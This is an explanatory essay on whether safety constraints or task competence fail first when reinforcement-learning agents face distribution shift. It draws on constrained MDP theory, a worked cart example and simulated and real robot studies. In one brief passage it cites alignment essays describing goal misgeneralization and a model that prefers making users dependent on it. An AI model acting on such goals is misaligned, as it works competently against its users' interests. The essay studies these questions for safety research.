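# When task competence fails before safety, or together with it, under distribution shift

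## The claim that safety breaks first, and what would count against it

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The software, called the agent, senses its surroundings, takes an action and receives a reward, which is a number that scores what happened. Over many repetitions it settles on a policy, a rule for choosing actions that tends to produce high reward. The total reward from one run, or episode, is the agent's return. Researchers have trained agents this way to play Go and StarCraft, race drones and control robots. Most of that training takes place in simulators, where a crash does no physical damage.

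Outside a simulator crashes do cost something, and a single score handles that badly. Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, spelled out the difficulty. A designer who folds safety into the reward has to pick the size of the penalty for dangerous behavior, and has no way to check the choice before running the training. Too small a penalty produces an unsafe agent, and too severe a one may produce an agent that learns nothing at all. They recommended keeping two separate accounts, using what was already the de facto standard for the purpose, the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). In a CMDP the agent collects reward as before, but a second signal, the cost, counts unsafe events, and the agent has to keep its expected total cost within a limit, the budget. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution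 Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write the problem as a search for the policy π that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t C(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d$$

Here $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state of the world and the agent's action at step t, R and C are the reward and the cost that follow, and d is the budget. The discount factor γ, a number a little below 1, makes later steps count for less. E is an average over many episodes.

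In practice the cost is often simple. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a collection of simulated test environments, includes running tasks in which faster movement earns more reward, but each step above a speed limit incurs a cost of 1 and every other step a cost of 0. In other tasks the agent incurs a cost for entering a marked hazard area or touching a vase. Most of this literature calls an agent safe as long as its average cost stays within a budget. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, give 25 as a typical budget in these environments, but they argue that it should be zero where any collision would be a catastrophe. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, object that an average treats rare severe events as equal to frequent mild ones. An agent that incurs a cost of 20 in every episode has the same expected cost as one that incurs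 nothing in nineteen episodes and 400 in the twentieth, so both pass a budget of 25.

The formula also assumes one fixed environment, but agents often have to work in others. A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions an agent trained in and those it works in. In a dynamics shift, the environment responds differently to the same actions, for example because the load is heavier or the floor is slippery. In an observation shift, the agent's inputs change, as when a camera lens gets dirty or a street looks unlike any in the training data. Research on how such shifts affect constraints is surprisingly recent. In *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues (2020) wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had investigated how a change in the environment affects an agent's ability to satisfy constraints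 at test time. Six years later, Kwon and colleagues found that work on generalization had still mainly measured reward.

### The asymmetry claim

The asymmetry claim is that safety constraints generalize less reliably than task competence under distribution shift, so the agent keeps doing its job but stops respecting its limits.

The best-known version of the claim, which concerns advanced AI in general, comes from Soares's 2022 essay *A central AI alignment problem*. It argues that capabilities generalize further than alignment, meaning the fit between a system's goals and what its makers intended. Many different training situations teach the same lessons about accurate thinking and effective planning because the same logic underlies them all, the essay argues, but nothing comparable pulls a system's goals toward the ones its makers had in mind. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise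 well*, a more recent essay from the AI company Goodfire, adds a mechanism. Suppose a model has picked up the false rule that logarithm problems usually have answers starting with 2. Eventually some code that depends on a logarithm will misbehave, and the model can trace the fault to the rule and drop it. If a model has picked up a preference for making its users dependent on it, no such error will expose the preference.

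A reinforcement learning agent usually receives reward at every step, so it constantly gets information about how well it is doing the task. It gets much less information about safety, because unsafe events are rare and successful training makes them rarer. If one in ten of 1,000 practice episodes contains a violation, the agent has about 100 examples and can estimate the violation rate to within roughly 10 percent. If only one in a thousand does, it has about one example, and the typical error is as large as the rate itself.

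Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026) proved a related result in *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration*. They study a score for how close a state is to a safety violation, defined as the average of $\gamma^N$, where N is the number of steps until the first violation. The score is near 1 when a violation is imminent and near 0 when it is far off, and the agent has to estimate it from samples. Under mild assumptions, for states where a violation is inevitable but still far off, a safer policy makes N more variable, and the upper bound on the estimation error grows with that variability. The estimate can therefore get worse as the policy gets safer, and a policy that relies on a worse estimate becomes less safe again. They point out that sparse rewards don't cause the same problem, because an agent that succeeds more often has more successes to learn from.

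This argument works well for rare violations, but many constraints do not fit it. The speed limit in *Safety-Gymnasium* produces a signal at every step, just as the reward does, and an agent whose reward depends on speed will hit the limit constantly early in training. The argument also concerns learning under fixed conditions. If an agent estimates danger poorly in its training environment, there is some reason to expect trouble under shift, but that does not settle whether safety or return will degrade faster.

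In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) offer the clearest recent research case for the claim. They trained agents to imitate a teacher on one set of tasks, then measured how far the agents' actions strayed from the teacher's on new tasks. Some teachers just did the task, and others did it safely. When the task was to fly a simulated quadcopter to a given point, errors on the training tasks were low for every teacher, between 0.3 and 0.8. On new target points, the error was about 25 with the teacher that ignored safety, about 145 with a teacher that steered around banned regions, and about 194 with a teacher trained to withstand disturbing forces. The pattern was milder for a small language model handling customer records, where the error on new tasks was 16.9 with the unsafe teacher and 25.9 with the safe one.

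Their explanation is that the rule leading from a task to a safe way of doing it is more complicated than the rule leading from a task to any way of doing it. For a simple class of linear control problems, they measure this complexity by the Lipschitz constant, which is the most that the correct controller can change per unit of change in the task. They prove that the constant for safe control is at least the constant for ordinary control times a factor that depends on the system. This factor is very large for some systems but below 1 for others, where the theorem no longer guarantees that safe control has the larger constant. In their simulations, however, the estimated ratio of the two constants was always above 1.

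I would put a fair amount of weight on this if the question were about new tasks.

This is weaker evidence about changed physics, because the quadcopter's body and the air around it stayed the same, and all the agents learned by imitation. The error also measures distance from a teacher. An agent can depart from a cautious teacher in a harmless direction, so we can't tell from an error of 194 how many quadcopters entered a banned region.

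Evidence from language models is similarly incomplete. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that extra training on "aligned" documents changed a model's behavior on tests close to the training material, but that the effect faded on more realistic chat and agent tests. On those tests, models trained on aligned documents scored about the same as models trained on misaligned ones, so the influence of both kinds of documents faded. The comparison doesn't show how well the models' task competence held up on the same tests.

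Some researchers dispute the claim. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the debate, contrasts the views of Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky with those of Quintin Pope and Beren Millidge. Millidge argues that alignment probably generalizes further than capabilities. Optimists argue that a robust motivation to be obedient can guide a system through many different situations. Pessimists doubt that the motivation would survive a shift that keeps changing the system's ideas and options, and the reviewer thinks that no observation of present systems can settle the question. Ray and colleagues made a related conjecture in robotics in 2019. They wrote that a reward function for assembling widgets is of little use for assembling doodads, whereas a cost function for striking a human applies whatever the robot is building. However, their point is about the rule, and an agent may become unable to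 follow a rule that still applies.

### Four outcomes, and an order

After a distribution shift, an agent may keep or lose its task competence, and it may stay within its safety limits or break them. An agent that keeps both competence and safety is robust. The asymmetry claim predicts that the agent will stay competent but break its safety limits. A robot that stalls without touching anyone has lost competence but kept safety, while one that topples onto a bystander has lost both.

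*2-D Robustness* (Mikulik, 2019) similarly plots AI systems in general by capability and alignment, and suggests that for some systems total confusion might be preferable to competent pursuit of the wrong objective. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) calls the competent kind of failure goal misgeneralization. Mikulik conceded that there was no obvious way to measure either axis. A CMDP supplies two measures, return and cost, though the cost covers only the harms its designers thought to include.

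The four outcomes describe a single shift of a single size. Asking what breaks *first* requires a shift whose size, x, can increase, such as extra load in kilograms, slope in degrees, or the amount of noise in a camera image. Before looking at any results, the experimenter fixes the budget and a floor, which is the lowest return that still counts as doing the job. The experimenter then increases x from zero and notes where the average cost passes the budget and where the return drops below the floor. The failure is safety-first if the cost passes the budget at a smaller x, competence-first if the return drops below the floor at a smaller x, and joint if both happen at about the same x.

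As long as the changes are roughly proportional to x, two divisions give the answer:

$$x_{\text{safety}} = \frac{\text{budget} - \text{cost in training conditions}}{\text{rise in cost per unit of shift}} \qquad x_{\text{competence}} = \frac{\text{return in training conditions} - \text{floor}}{\text{fall in return per unit of shift}}$$

The numerator on the left is the slack, which is how far the agent's cost is below its budget before any shift. Suppose the budget is 25 and the cost rises by 2 per unit of shift, while the return starts at 100, falls by 5 per unit and has a floor of 80. The table varies only the agent's cost in its training conditions.

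| Cost in training conditions | Slack | Budget breaks at | Floor breaks at | Order of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 1 | x = 0.5 | x = 4 | Safety-first |
| 17 | 8 | x = 4 | x = 4 | Joint |
| 15 | 10 | x = 5 | x = 4 | Competence-first |

Neither sensitivity changed between the rows. The agent in the top row is no worse at generalizing its restraint than the agent in the bottom row, but it started with less slack. This is a problem for the asymmetry claim, which is supposed to be about generalization. When a study finds that safety fails first, the reason may only be that the agent had a slack of 1.

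A slack of 1 is also realistic. An agent that maximizes return under a cost limit has every incentive to go right up to the limit wherever more risk brings more reward. One common training method raises a penalty on cost while the agent is over the limit and lowers it while the agent is under, which tends to keep the cost near the limit. Other methods leave more slack. Mankowitz and colleagues trained some agents against the worst case among several altered simulators, and in a walking task with changed thigh lengths those agents ended up well below the cost limit. They describe this as possibly too conservative, but the gap counts as slack in determining whether safety or competence fails first.

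We should be equally suspicious of the floor. With a training cost of 24 and a floor of 98, competence breaks at 0.4, just before safety. With a training cost of 15 and a floor of 60, competence lasts until 8 and safety again breaks first. Anyone who picks the floor after seeing the curves can therefore choose which breaks first. Some standard measurements also leave out information readers need. Mankowitz and colleagues report the overshoot, which is the amount by which the average cost exceeds the budget, or zero if it doesn't, so agents with costs of 24 and 15 look identical until one exceeds the budget. They also report a penalized return, which is the return minus 1,000 times the overshoot. This is a sensible way to rank agents, but on its own it can't show whether return or constraint satisfaction got worse.

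A budget of zero, which Wagner and colleagues favor, is the limiting case of the formula. No agent can have any slack in cost, so safety breaks at the first shift that causes any violation. An agent may still have a margin of distance or time, and its cost will stay at zero until that margin runs out.

### A cart, a mark and a wall

A cart on a straight track shows how this works physically. Its task is to reach a mark 20 m from the start within 8 seconds, and the unsafe event is hitting a wall at 21 m. Its fixed policy is to accelerate at 2 m/s² up to 4 m/s, hold that speed, and start braking at 4 m/s² when it is 2 m short of the mark. Under normal conditions, the cart takes 2 seconds and 4 m to get up to speed, covers the next 14 m in 3.5 seconds, and brakes for 1 second over the last 2 m, stopping on the mark after 6.5 seconds.

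If the brakes lose half their strength, the cart needs 4 m instead of 2 m to stop from 4 m/s, but it has only 3 m before the wall. It still completes the task, passing the mark comfortably on time after about 6.1 seconds, but it fails on safety because it hits the wall at 2 m/s.

With the brakes restored and the top speed halved instead, the cart reaches 2 m/s within the first metre, then takes 8.5 seconds to reach its braking point at 18 m. It brakes to a stop in half a metre. The cart stops safely but late, after 10 seconds and 1.5 m short of the mark.

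The policy was identical in both runs, and each shift halved one physical quantity. Which quantity was halved decided the order of failure. The margin also mattered. The metre between the mark and the wall serves as slack, and the brakes have to lose a third of their strength before the cart uses it up. With the wall at 22.5 m, the cart with half its braking would have stopped half a metre short of it. The definition of the task mattered too. If the task had been to *stop* on the mark, weak brakes would have made the cart fail at that as well, and the same crash would count as joint failure.

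When both shifts are applied together, the cart travels at only 2 m/s, so even the weakened brakes can stop it within 1 m. It stops at 19 m after 10.5 seconds, missing its deadline but not hitting the wall. A log of this run might suggest that the cart is safe, but its brakes are just as weak as they were in the run that ended in a crash.

### When doing nothing scores as safe

The slow cart with bad brakes is a mild case of a general problem, trivial safety. An agent that stands still never exceeds a speed limit and is never in a hazard area unless it starts in one. On many benchmarks, it would get a perfect safety score and a return of about zero. Training can produce something close to this even without distribution shift.

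Wagner and colleagues complain that existing methods, when faced with strict constraints, either violate them or satisfy them but perform extremely poorly at the task. In one of their examples, an agent starts at a fork where one branch leads to a second choice. The right move there earns the reward, and the wrong move risks a cost. The best policy takes that branch and then moves correctly, for full reward and no cost. Constrained Policy Optimization, a well-known method, responds to any remaining risk by making the update that reduces cost the most. In this example it can therefore never make the agent more likely to take the branch, because reaching the second choice more often creates more chances of a wrong move. An agent that starts out taking the branch half the time can never earn more than half of the attainable return.

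*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) contains a measured case. In a simulated task where a car has to press buttons, a method called VICRL cut the cost by 88 percent, to about 35, while its reward collapsed to −14.12 and it failed the task. On a chart of cost alone it would look like a triumph. (Even so, 35 would break a budget of 25.)

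A dynamics shift can also leave a good agent with no violations only because it can no longer do the task. If a changed load leaves a robot unable to walk, it will commit no speeding violations, and by the definitions above the failure is competence-first. A defender of the asymmetry claim can fairly reply that the robot's restraint was never tested, since it might well have broken the limit if it had been able to walk. Such cases still count against the claim as a practical forecast, because the people near the robot are unhurt whatever the reason, but they are much weaker evidence against it as an account of what generalizes.

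Comparing cost with progress partly solves this problem. Suppose an agent earns a return of 100 at a cost of 15 in training, and a return of 20 at a cost of 8 after a shift. The raw cost has fallen by almost half, but the cost per point of return has risen from 0.15 to 0.4. At that rate, an agent that recovered its full return would have a cost of 40, exceeding a budget of 25. The ratio becomes useless as the return approaches zero, so it does not help with the robot that does not move at all.

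The reason an agent stopped also matters. If a vehicle detects unfamiliar conditions and brakes, the braking had to work under the shift to keep it safe. This is safe inaction: stopping, slowing or abstaining in a setting where doing so causes no harm. A vehicle that stops because its motor died has not shown caution. Stopping is safe only in some settings, since a parked cart is harmless on an empty track but dangerous on a level crossing, and a drone that shuts off its rotors falls. Where stopping is dangerous, an agent that loses its competence but stays within its budget must still be acting correctly in some way, so a competence-first failure there is much stronger evidence against the claim that safety breaks first.

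## Simulated robots with altered bodies: return and constraint satisfaction decline together

In 2020, Mankowitz and colleagues at DeepMind trained simulated robots with one body, froze their policies, and ran those policies on altered bodies, such as ones with longer legs or a heavier pole, while recording both return and constraint cost.

The experiments used three simulated machines: a cartpole, a walker and a quadruped. The cartpole is a cart on a rail with a hinged pole, which the agent has to swing up and balance by moving the cart. The walker has two legs and the quadruped has four. Every episode lasts 1,000 steps, and the return cannot exceed 1,000. Each machine had its own constraint. The cartpole's pole had to turn slowly whenever it was near upright, the walker had to keep all its joints below a speed limit, and the quadruped had to keep its joint angles within a set range. The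 budget applied to the average cost per step. In the main experiments it was 0.115 for the cartpole, 0.1 for the walker and 0.7 for the quadruped.

The first test covered ten tasks. An ordinary constrained agent learned each one on the original body, where it solved the task and stayed within its cost budget on average. The researchers then changed the body or its mechanics by increasing amounts. Larger changes lowered the return and pushed the cost further over budget.

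So both task performance and constraint satisfaction declined. The test doesn't establish which failed first, because the researchers set no minimum acceptable return. The two curves are also hard to compare by eye, since return can start falling at the smallest change to the body, while overshoot stays at zero until the margin below the constraint limit is used up.

The choice of constraints probably explains some of the joint decline. A pole that whips past the upright position breaks its speed limit and also fails to balance. A walker that stumbles on unfamiliar legs may jerk its joints to catch itself, losing reward and exceeding the joint limit in the same movement. Satisfying these constraints is close to doing the task well, so an agent that loses control of the body is likely to fail at both. The cartpole's overshoot rose even though it could have failed the task without breaking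 the limit, by letting the pole hang down and never get near upright.

### Making one robust without the other

Mankowitz and colleagues then tried to train agents that could cope with altered bodies. Their full method solves a worst-case version of the constrained problem:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{p \in P}\; \mathbb{E}_{p,\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{p \in P}\; \mathbb{E}_{p,\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t C(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d$$

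P is a set of possible bodies, three in these experiments, including the original. The agent acts only in the original body, but at each step the simulator also computes where the same action would have led in the other two. The agent updates its estimate of future return using whichever of the three outcomes gives the lowest return, and its estimate of future cost using whichever gives the highest cost.

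An agent can prepare for the worst case in return only, in cost only, or in both, so the experiment can separate the effects of the two as well as rank algorithms. The researchers built these versions on two standard learning algorithms, D4PG and DMPO, and tested them on six tasks with bodies that none of the agents had trained on. The table gives the averages.

| Made robust | Return (D4PG) | Overshoot (D4PG) | Return (DMPO) | Overshoot (DMPO) |
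|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 673 | 0.18 | 599 | 0.19 |
| Return only | 708 | 0.17 | 686 | 0.19 |
| Constraint only | 684 | 0.11 | 674 | 0.12 |
| Both | 734 | 0.10 | 752 | 0.10 |

The returns have reported spreads of 57 to 93 points, so the small differences in the first column mean little. The overshoots show a clearer pattern, with spreads of about 0.04 to 0.05. Training for a robust constraint cut them by more than a third, but training for robust return hardly changed them.

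This result fits poorly with the idea that return and constraint satisfaction decline from a single common cause. If both declined only because the policy loses control of an unfamiliar body, training that restores control should improve both. With DMPO, robust-return training recovered 87 points of return but did not change the overshoot. Another possible explanation is that a walker that has regained its stride also moves more, so it has more chances to exceed a joint speed limit, which could offset the safety benefit of better control. The averages can't distinguish these explanations, but under either one, making return more robust did not also make constraint satisfaction more robust.

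The reverse was less clear-cut, because robust-constraint training raised the DMPO agent's return by 75 points, almost as much as training for return did. The results give the asymmetry claim some support, since safety under shift had to be trained for specifically in these tasks, but that training required only two extra bodies in the simulator.

The ordinary D4PG agent's averages also look rather bad for safety. It still earned about two thirds of the maximum return, but overshooting the cartpole budget of 0.115 by 0.18 would mean a cost of nearly 0.3, more than twice the limit. The agent would count as competent but unsafe if the minimum acceptable return were 600, and as failing on both measures if it were 700.

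These are also averages over very large changes. The test torsos were 1.4 to 1.9 times their original length and the quadruped's shins 3.4 to 4.8 times, while the pole's mass ranged from half to eight times the original. Even before the smallest shin change tested, an agent could have exceeded its safety budget and fallen below any reasonable floor on return, in either order.

Mankowitz and colleagues suggested that the order might vary. They recommended the constraint-only version for domains where changes are expected to hurt constraint satisfaction much more than return. But they named no such domain and were advising on which method to choose, so the remark is weak evidence.

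Their penalized return, which subtracts a penalty for exceeding the budget, makes it even harder to tell the order in which competence and safety fail. The ordinary D4PG agent does most of its job but exceeds its budget, and its penalized return is 491. An agent that did only half its job, earning a return of 491, and never exceeded its budget would get the same score. The researchers' charts of individual tasks are better because they overlay the return and the penalized return, so the gap between them shows the overshoot, though the charts still don't show how far an agent stayed below its budget.

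In the walking task with altered thighs, where the agents with robust constraints stayed so far within the limit, the two agents without them had also learned to satisfy it fairly easily on the original body. Their training penalty for enforcing the limit quickly dropped to zero, so they needed no continuing pressure to stay within it. They still did badly at satisfying it with the new thighs. This shows that ordinary agents don't fail only because a penalty has held them right at the limit, since whatever slack these two had was too small for this change.

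### Other ways of preparing for a new body

Two later studies used the same family of machines with a simpler safety measure. *Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees* (2023) and *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), by Queeney and Benosman, count unsafe steps and set a limit of 100 out of 1,000. Agents learned five tasks in one environment and then faced a range of altered environments. An ordinary constrained agent stayed within the limit in 51 percent of cases.

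The studies compared four remedies. Domain randomization, which engineers developed mainly for moving policies from simulation to real robots, trains the agent in many variants of the simulated world. Adversarial training lets an opponent choose some of the agent's actions in order to raise the agent's cost. The other two methods keep the training environment unchanged and make the agent's estimates more pessimistic, by computing them as if each movement had turned out somewhat worse than it did. The table gives return and cost as multiples of the ordinary agent's results in the same altered environments.

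| Training | Cases within budget | Return | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary constrained | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Domain randomization | 76% | 1.14 | 0.72 |
| Domain randomization, wrong parameter | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Risk-averse estimates | 80% | 1.08 | 0.51 |
| Optimal transport perturbations | 87% | 1.06 | 0.34 |
| Adversary, 10% of actions | 88% | 0.95 | 0.28 |

Most of the remedies improved return and safety together, as one would expect if loss of control causes much of both failures, but they ranked differently on the two measures. Domain randomization produced the highest return but left almost a quarter of cases over budget, even though it had trained on half of the test environments. *Optimal Transport Perturbations* attributes this to domain randomization's focus on average performance. Mankowitz and colleagues had seen a similar pattern with a softer version of their own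 method, which averaged over the three bodies instead of taking the worst. It did nearly as well overall as the worst-case version but tended to do worse when the changes were large.

The adversarial agent was the safest and the only one to earn less than the ordinary agent. When the opponent chose 5 percent of actions instead of 10, the return rose to 1.05 and the share within budget fell to 82 percent. The agents trained with optimal transport perturbations did usually earn less than the ordinary agent on the *original* body, but their lower safety costs left them more room under the budget on altered bodies.

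The most sobering result is in the row for the wrong parameter, where the designers randomized one physical property in training but a different one changed at test time. The randomization barely improved either return or safety, so an agent that is robust to longer legs can still fail when its legs are heavier.

### Measuring against the size of the change

To show whether return or constraint satisfaction fails first, an experiment has to increase the shift in many small steps and record both return and safety cost at each. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) varies a walker's mass, inertia, friction and motor torque separately in its main test, from 0.5 to 1.5 times normal in increments of 0.1, with five training runs per setting. But it reports only return, so it can't show which fails first.

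*Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports both return and constraint satisfaction, but at only one level of disturbance. It limits peak cost instead of total cost, and tests on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. The agent trained with disturbed dynamics had a lower return than the others during training. In the disturbed test, it had the highest return and kept its peak cost under the limit. It had trained at a disturbance of 2.0 and was tested at 1.5, so the result shows that training with disturbances works, but is little evidence about disturbances stronger than those in training.

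*Learning When to Act* (2026) shows more clearly how safety margins limit the effect of a shift. It pairs learned controllers with a safety override that takes over when the machine is predicted to leave its safe range. A pendulum with a safety margin of 1.9 degrees needed the override on about 30 percent of steps when its mass dropped to 0.7 times normal. A quadrotor drone with a margin of 9 degrees needed it on at most 0.2 percent of steps after the same changes in mass. The machines also differ in other ways, so the margin may not explain the whole gap.

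The direction of the shift mattered as well as its size. At 1.3 times its normal mass, the pendulum moved more slowly, and the override was active on only 5 percent of steps. A simple fixed controller that failed on the pendulum at normal mass succeeded on the heavier one. Moving further from training conditions does not always make the task harder, so a sweep in one direction can miss the failure entirely.

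### Agents that have to infer the physics

*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) reports the most detailed recent tests. Simulated robots had to reach goals, press buttons, push objects and drive in circles while avoiding hazards or staying inside a boundary. At the start of each training episode, the simulator drew new values for gravity, damping, mass, inertia and friction, between 0.3 and 1.7 times normal. The tests with unfamiliar values used 0.15 to 0.3 or 1.7 to 2.5 times normal.

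Two of the existing methods, Constrained Policy Optimization and Sauté (which adds the remaining safety budget to what the agent senses), kept their rates of unsafe steps low in the unfamiliar tests but earned little return. Both already gave up return for safety during training, where the cost limit was zero, so their low return in the tests is poor evidence that the shift made competence fail before safety. The other existing methods varied widely from run to run and did not hold a steady balance between return and safety. The experimenters gave all the existing methods the true physical values, an advantage that a real robot would lack.

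It is also hard to tell whether competence or safety failed first for the remaining methods. For example, on one navigation task within the training range, 2.5 percent of the steps taken by a method called RCPO were unsafe, or 25 steps in an episode of 1,000. The limit was zero, so the agent had failed on safety before any shift. The unfamiliar tests also added two hazards to three of the four tasks, so an agent with the same skill and caution could hit more things.

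In a side experiment, Kwon and colleagues trained six existing algorithms with fixed physics and again with physics that changed every episode. For the simpler of the two robots, aggregate return fell 36 percent, from 25.87 with fixed physics to 16.49 with changing physics, and cost more than doubled, from 18.0 to 38.41. Since the agents trained separately under each condition, this comparison measures how much harder variable physics is to learn, and only indirectly how well a trained policy transfers.

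Even with such figures, whether safety or competence fails first depends on the return floor. Suppose the cost budget were 25 and both return and cost changed linearly between the two conditions. Cost would exceed the budget about 34 percent of the way along. With a floor at 80 percent of the original return, competence would fail 55 percent of the way along, after safety. With a floor at 90 percent, it would fail 28 percent of the way along, before safety.

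The team's method adds a shield that uses the agent's recent movements to estimate how the world currently responds. The shield then predicts where several candidate actions would lead and rejects any that would bring the robot too close to a hazard, with an extra margin for prediction error. The shield, combined with a training term that discourages unsafe actions, kept a good balance of return and safety under the unfamiliar physics. The method also beat RCPO on a HalfCheetah with a speed limit, in tests that changed 14 properties covering friction, body segment lengths and joint gearing.

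Kwon and colleagues explain the shield's stability by the fact that its rule, to keep a certain distance from obstacles, holds whatever the physics. This resembles the conjecture by Ray and colleagues that a cost function carries over to new settings better than a reward function does. Here the rule is explicit, and the part that has to adapt is the prediction. Their theorem identifies two ways in which that can go wrong:

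$$\text{long-run share of unsafe steps} \;\le\; \delta + \bar{\epsilon}\,(1-\delta)$$

The first term, δ, is the chance that a prediction misses by more than the margin allows, and its target was 2 percent. The other quantity, $\bar{\epsilon}$, is the share of steps on which no action passes the check. If that happens on one step in ten, the bound rises from 2 percent to almost 12. A heavy robot sliding on a slippery floor may have no action left that avoids the hazard, even if the shield predicts the collision accurately. The shield then picks the least bad candidate, and the robot's loss of control leads to a safety violation.

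## A race car and a four-legged robot moved from simulation to reality

When a policy moves from a simulator to a real machine, nobody has a complete list of what changed, as the experimenters did in the simulated tests. Roboticists call these differences the sim-to-real gap, which is a dynamics shift of unknown size and direction. Some of the best evidence on how this shift affects return and cost comes from *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025), which tested policies on a fast remote-controlled race car and the Unitree Go1, a dog-sized four-legged robot. The order in which task competence and safety failed differed between the two machines and, on the Go1, between training methods.

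### How an average over simulators hides danger

The usual remedy for the gap between simulation and reality is domain randomization, which the simulated tests also used. An engineer sets a plausible range for each physical quantity that the simulator may get wrong, such as friction or motor strength, and each simulated copy of the robot gets its own values from those ranges. If the real robot resembles some of the copies, the policy should work on it too. Domain randomization has a good record for getting robots to move. *MuJoCo Playground* (2025), the simulation library that supplied the Go1 task, reports policies that worked on a real Go1 with no further training.

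With a safety constraint added, the problem becomes

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[J_{\xi}(\pi)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[C_{\xi}(\pi)\big] \le d$$

where ξ is one set of physical values, $J_\xi$ and $C_\xi$ are the return and cost of the policy in a simulator with those values, and d is the budget. The average can hide a lot. If half of the simulated cars incur a cost of 10 and the other half 40, the policy just meets a budget of 25, but a real car that behaves like the worse half exceeds it by 15.

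All the simulators can also be wrong in the same direction. As and colleagues prove this with a small example. An agent chooses once between two actions and then stays forever in one of two states. In the "busy" state it collects a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 at every step, and in the "idle" state it collects neither. Suppose every simulator gives the bold action a 60 percent chance of leading to the busy state and the mild action a 50 percent chance, but the real chances are 70 and 60 percent. If the budget allows at most a 60 percent chance, training picks the bold action because it earns the most and just meets the budget in simulation. In reality the agent exceeds the budget, and adding more simulators of the same kind would not help.

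Reward and cost are equal in every state of this example, so the agent's return and cost both rise by a sixth when it moves from simulation to reality. The agent has lost no skill, but it breaks the constraint because its cost was already at the limit and the error happened to raise both numbers. If the bold action had led to the busy state only 50 percent of the time in reality, return and cost would both have fallen by a sixth and the agent would have met the constraint.

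Wider randomization ranges don't reliably fix this. In a simulated version of the car task, the team widened the range of the car's throttle parameter in four steps, from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, and the policy trained with domain randomization still broke the constraint. The test version of the car included tire forces that the training version lacked, and no throttle setting could reproduce their effect.

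### A penalty for disagreement

SPiDR stands for "Sim-to-real via Pessimistic Domain Randomization", and it makes one change to this recipe. At each training step, the simulator also computes where the same action would have taken the robot under n other sets of physical values. If the predicted next states differ, the agent's cost goes up:

$$\tilde{c}(s,a) = c(s,a) + \lambda\, v(s,a), \qquad v(s,a) = \sum_j \mathrm{Var}(s_{1,j},\dots,s_{n,j})$$

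Here $s_{i,j}$ is the i-th simulator's prediction for the j-th component of the next state, such as a position or a joint angle. The disagreement v is the sum of the variances of all the components, and λ is its weight. The budget doesn't change, so an agent with a budget of 25 that accumulates 5 in disagreement penalties has only 20 left for actual cost. The penalty therefore forces the agent to keep its actual cost below the budget, by a wider margin if it spends its time where the simulators disagree.

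Disagreement also tends to be highest where control is difficult. In a simulated cartpole, it generally grew with the strength of the action and peaked when the pole was near upright, where a small difference decides which way the pole falls. For a four-legged robot, it spiked around stumbles and flips. An agent can often lower the penalty by moving more gently.

### The car overshoots

The car has to reach a goal without hitting any of three obstacles or leaving a rectangular arena. At each step, its reward is how much closer it has moved to the goal, plus a bonus of 1 if it is within 0.3 of the goal, minus penalties for strong or jerky control. The distance terms add up to the car's net progress toward the goal, so driving past the goal and coming back doesn't reduce their total, but the car misses the bonus on every step it spends more than 0.3 away.

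On each step that the car touches an obstacle, it incurs a cost equal to its kinetic energy, so doubling the speed quadruples the cost. Each step outside the arena adds a cost of 1.

The team trained five policies for each method, entirely in simulation, then ran each policy five times on the real car while a motion-capture system tracked it. The policies from plain domain randomization had met the budget in simulation but far exceeded it on the real car. They also did worse at the task than SPiDR's policies because they often overshot the goal. SPiDR's policies drove more slowly, avoided overshooting and stayed within the budget.

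This is joint failure, much like that of the earlier cart with weak brakes when its task is to stop on the mark. A car that takes longer to stop than it did in simulation loses its bonus and keeps moving toward whatever is behind the goal. Slowing down helped with both problems, so there was no trade-off between caution and competence for this car.

However, the car experiment can't show which failure came first, because the team tested only one size of shift in the real world. The team also set no minimum return, so "worse at the task" here means worse than SPiDR.

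### The Go1 walks but breaks its joint limits

The Go1's task is to follow commands for its forward or backward, sideways, and turning velocity. Each random command lasts 1,000 control steps. The robot then gets roughly the reverse command for another 1,000 steps before a new random one. The reward comes from the *MuJoCo Playground* task, and the researchers added the cost. The cost is 1 at any step where a joint angle passes 75 percent of its limit in either direction, and 0 otherwise. They wanted to prevent excessive joint motion because the legs can hit each other before a joint reaches its limit, which can cause a fall or serious damage. They also chose joint angles because the real robot measures them accurately.

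Each policy ran ten trials on the real robot, and all policies received the same command sequences. Plain domain randomization again met the budget in simulation but exceeded it by a wide margin in reality. This time its return dropped by about as much as SPiDR's, while SPiDR stayed within the budget and completed every trial without falling. When the team repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm, domain randomization again satisfied the constraint only in simulation.

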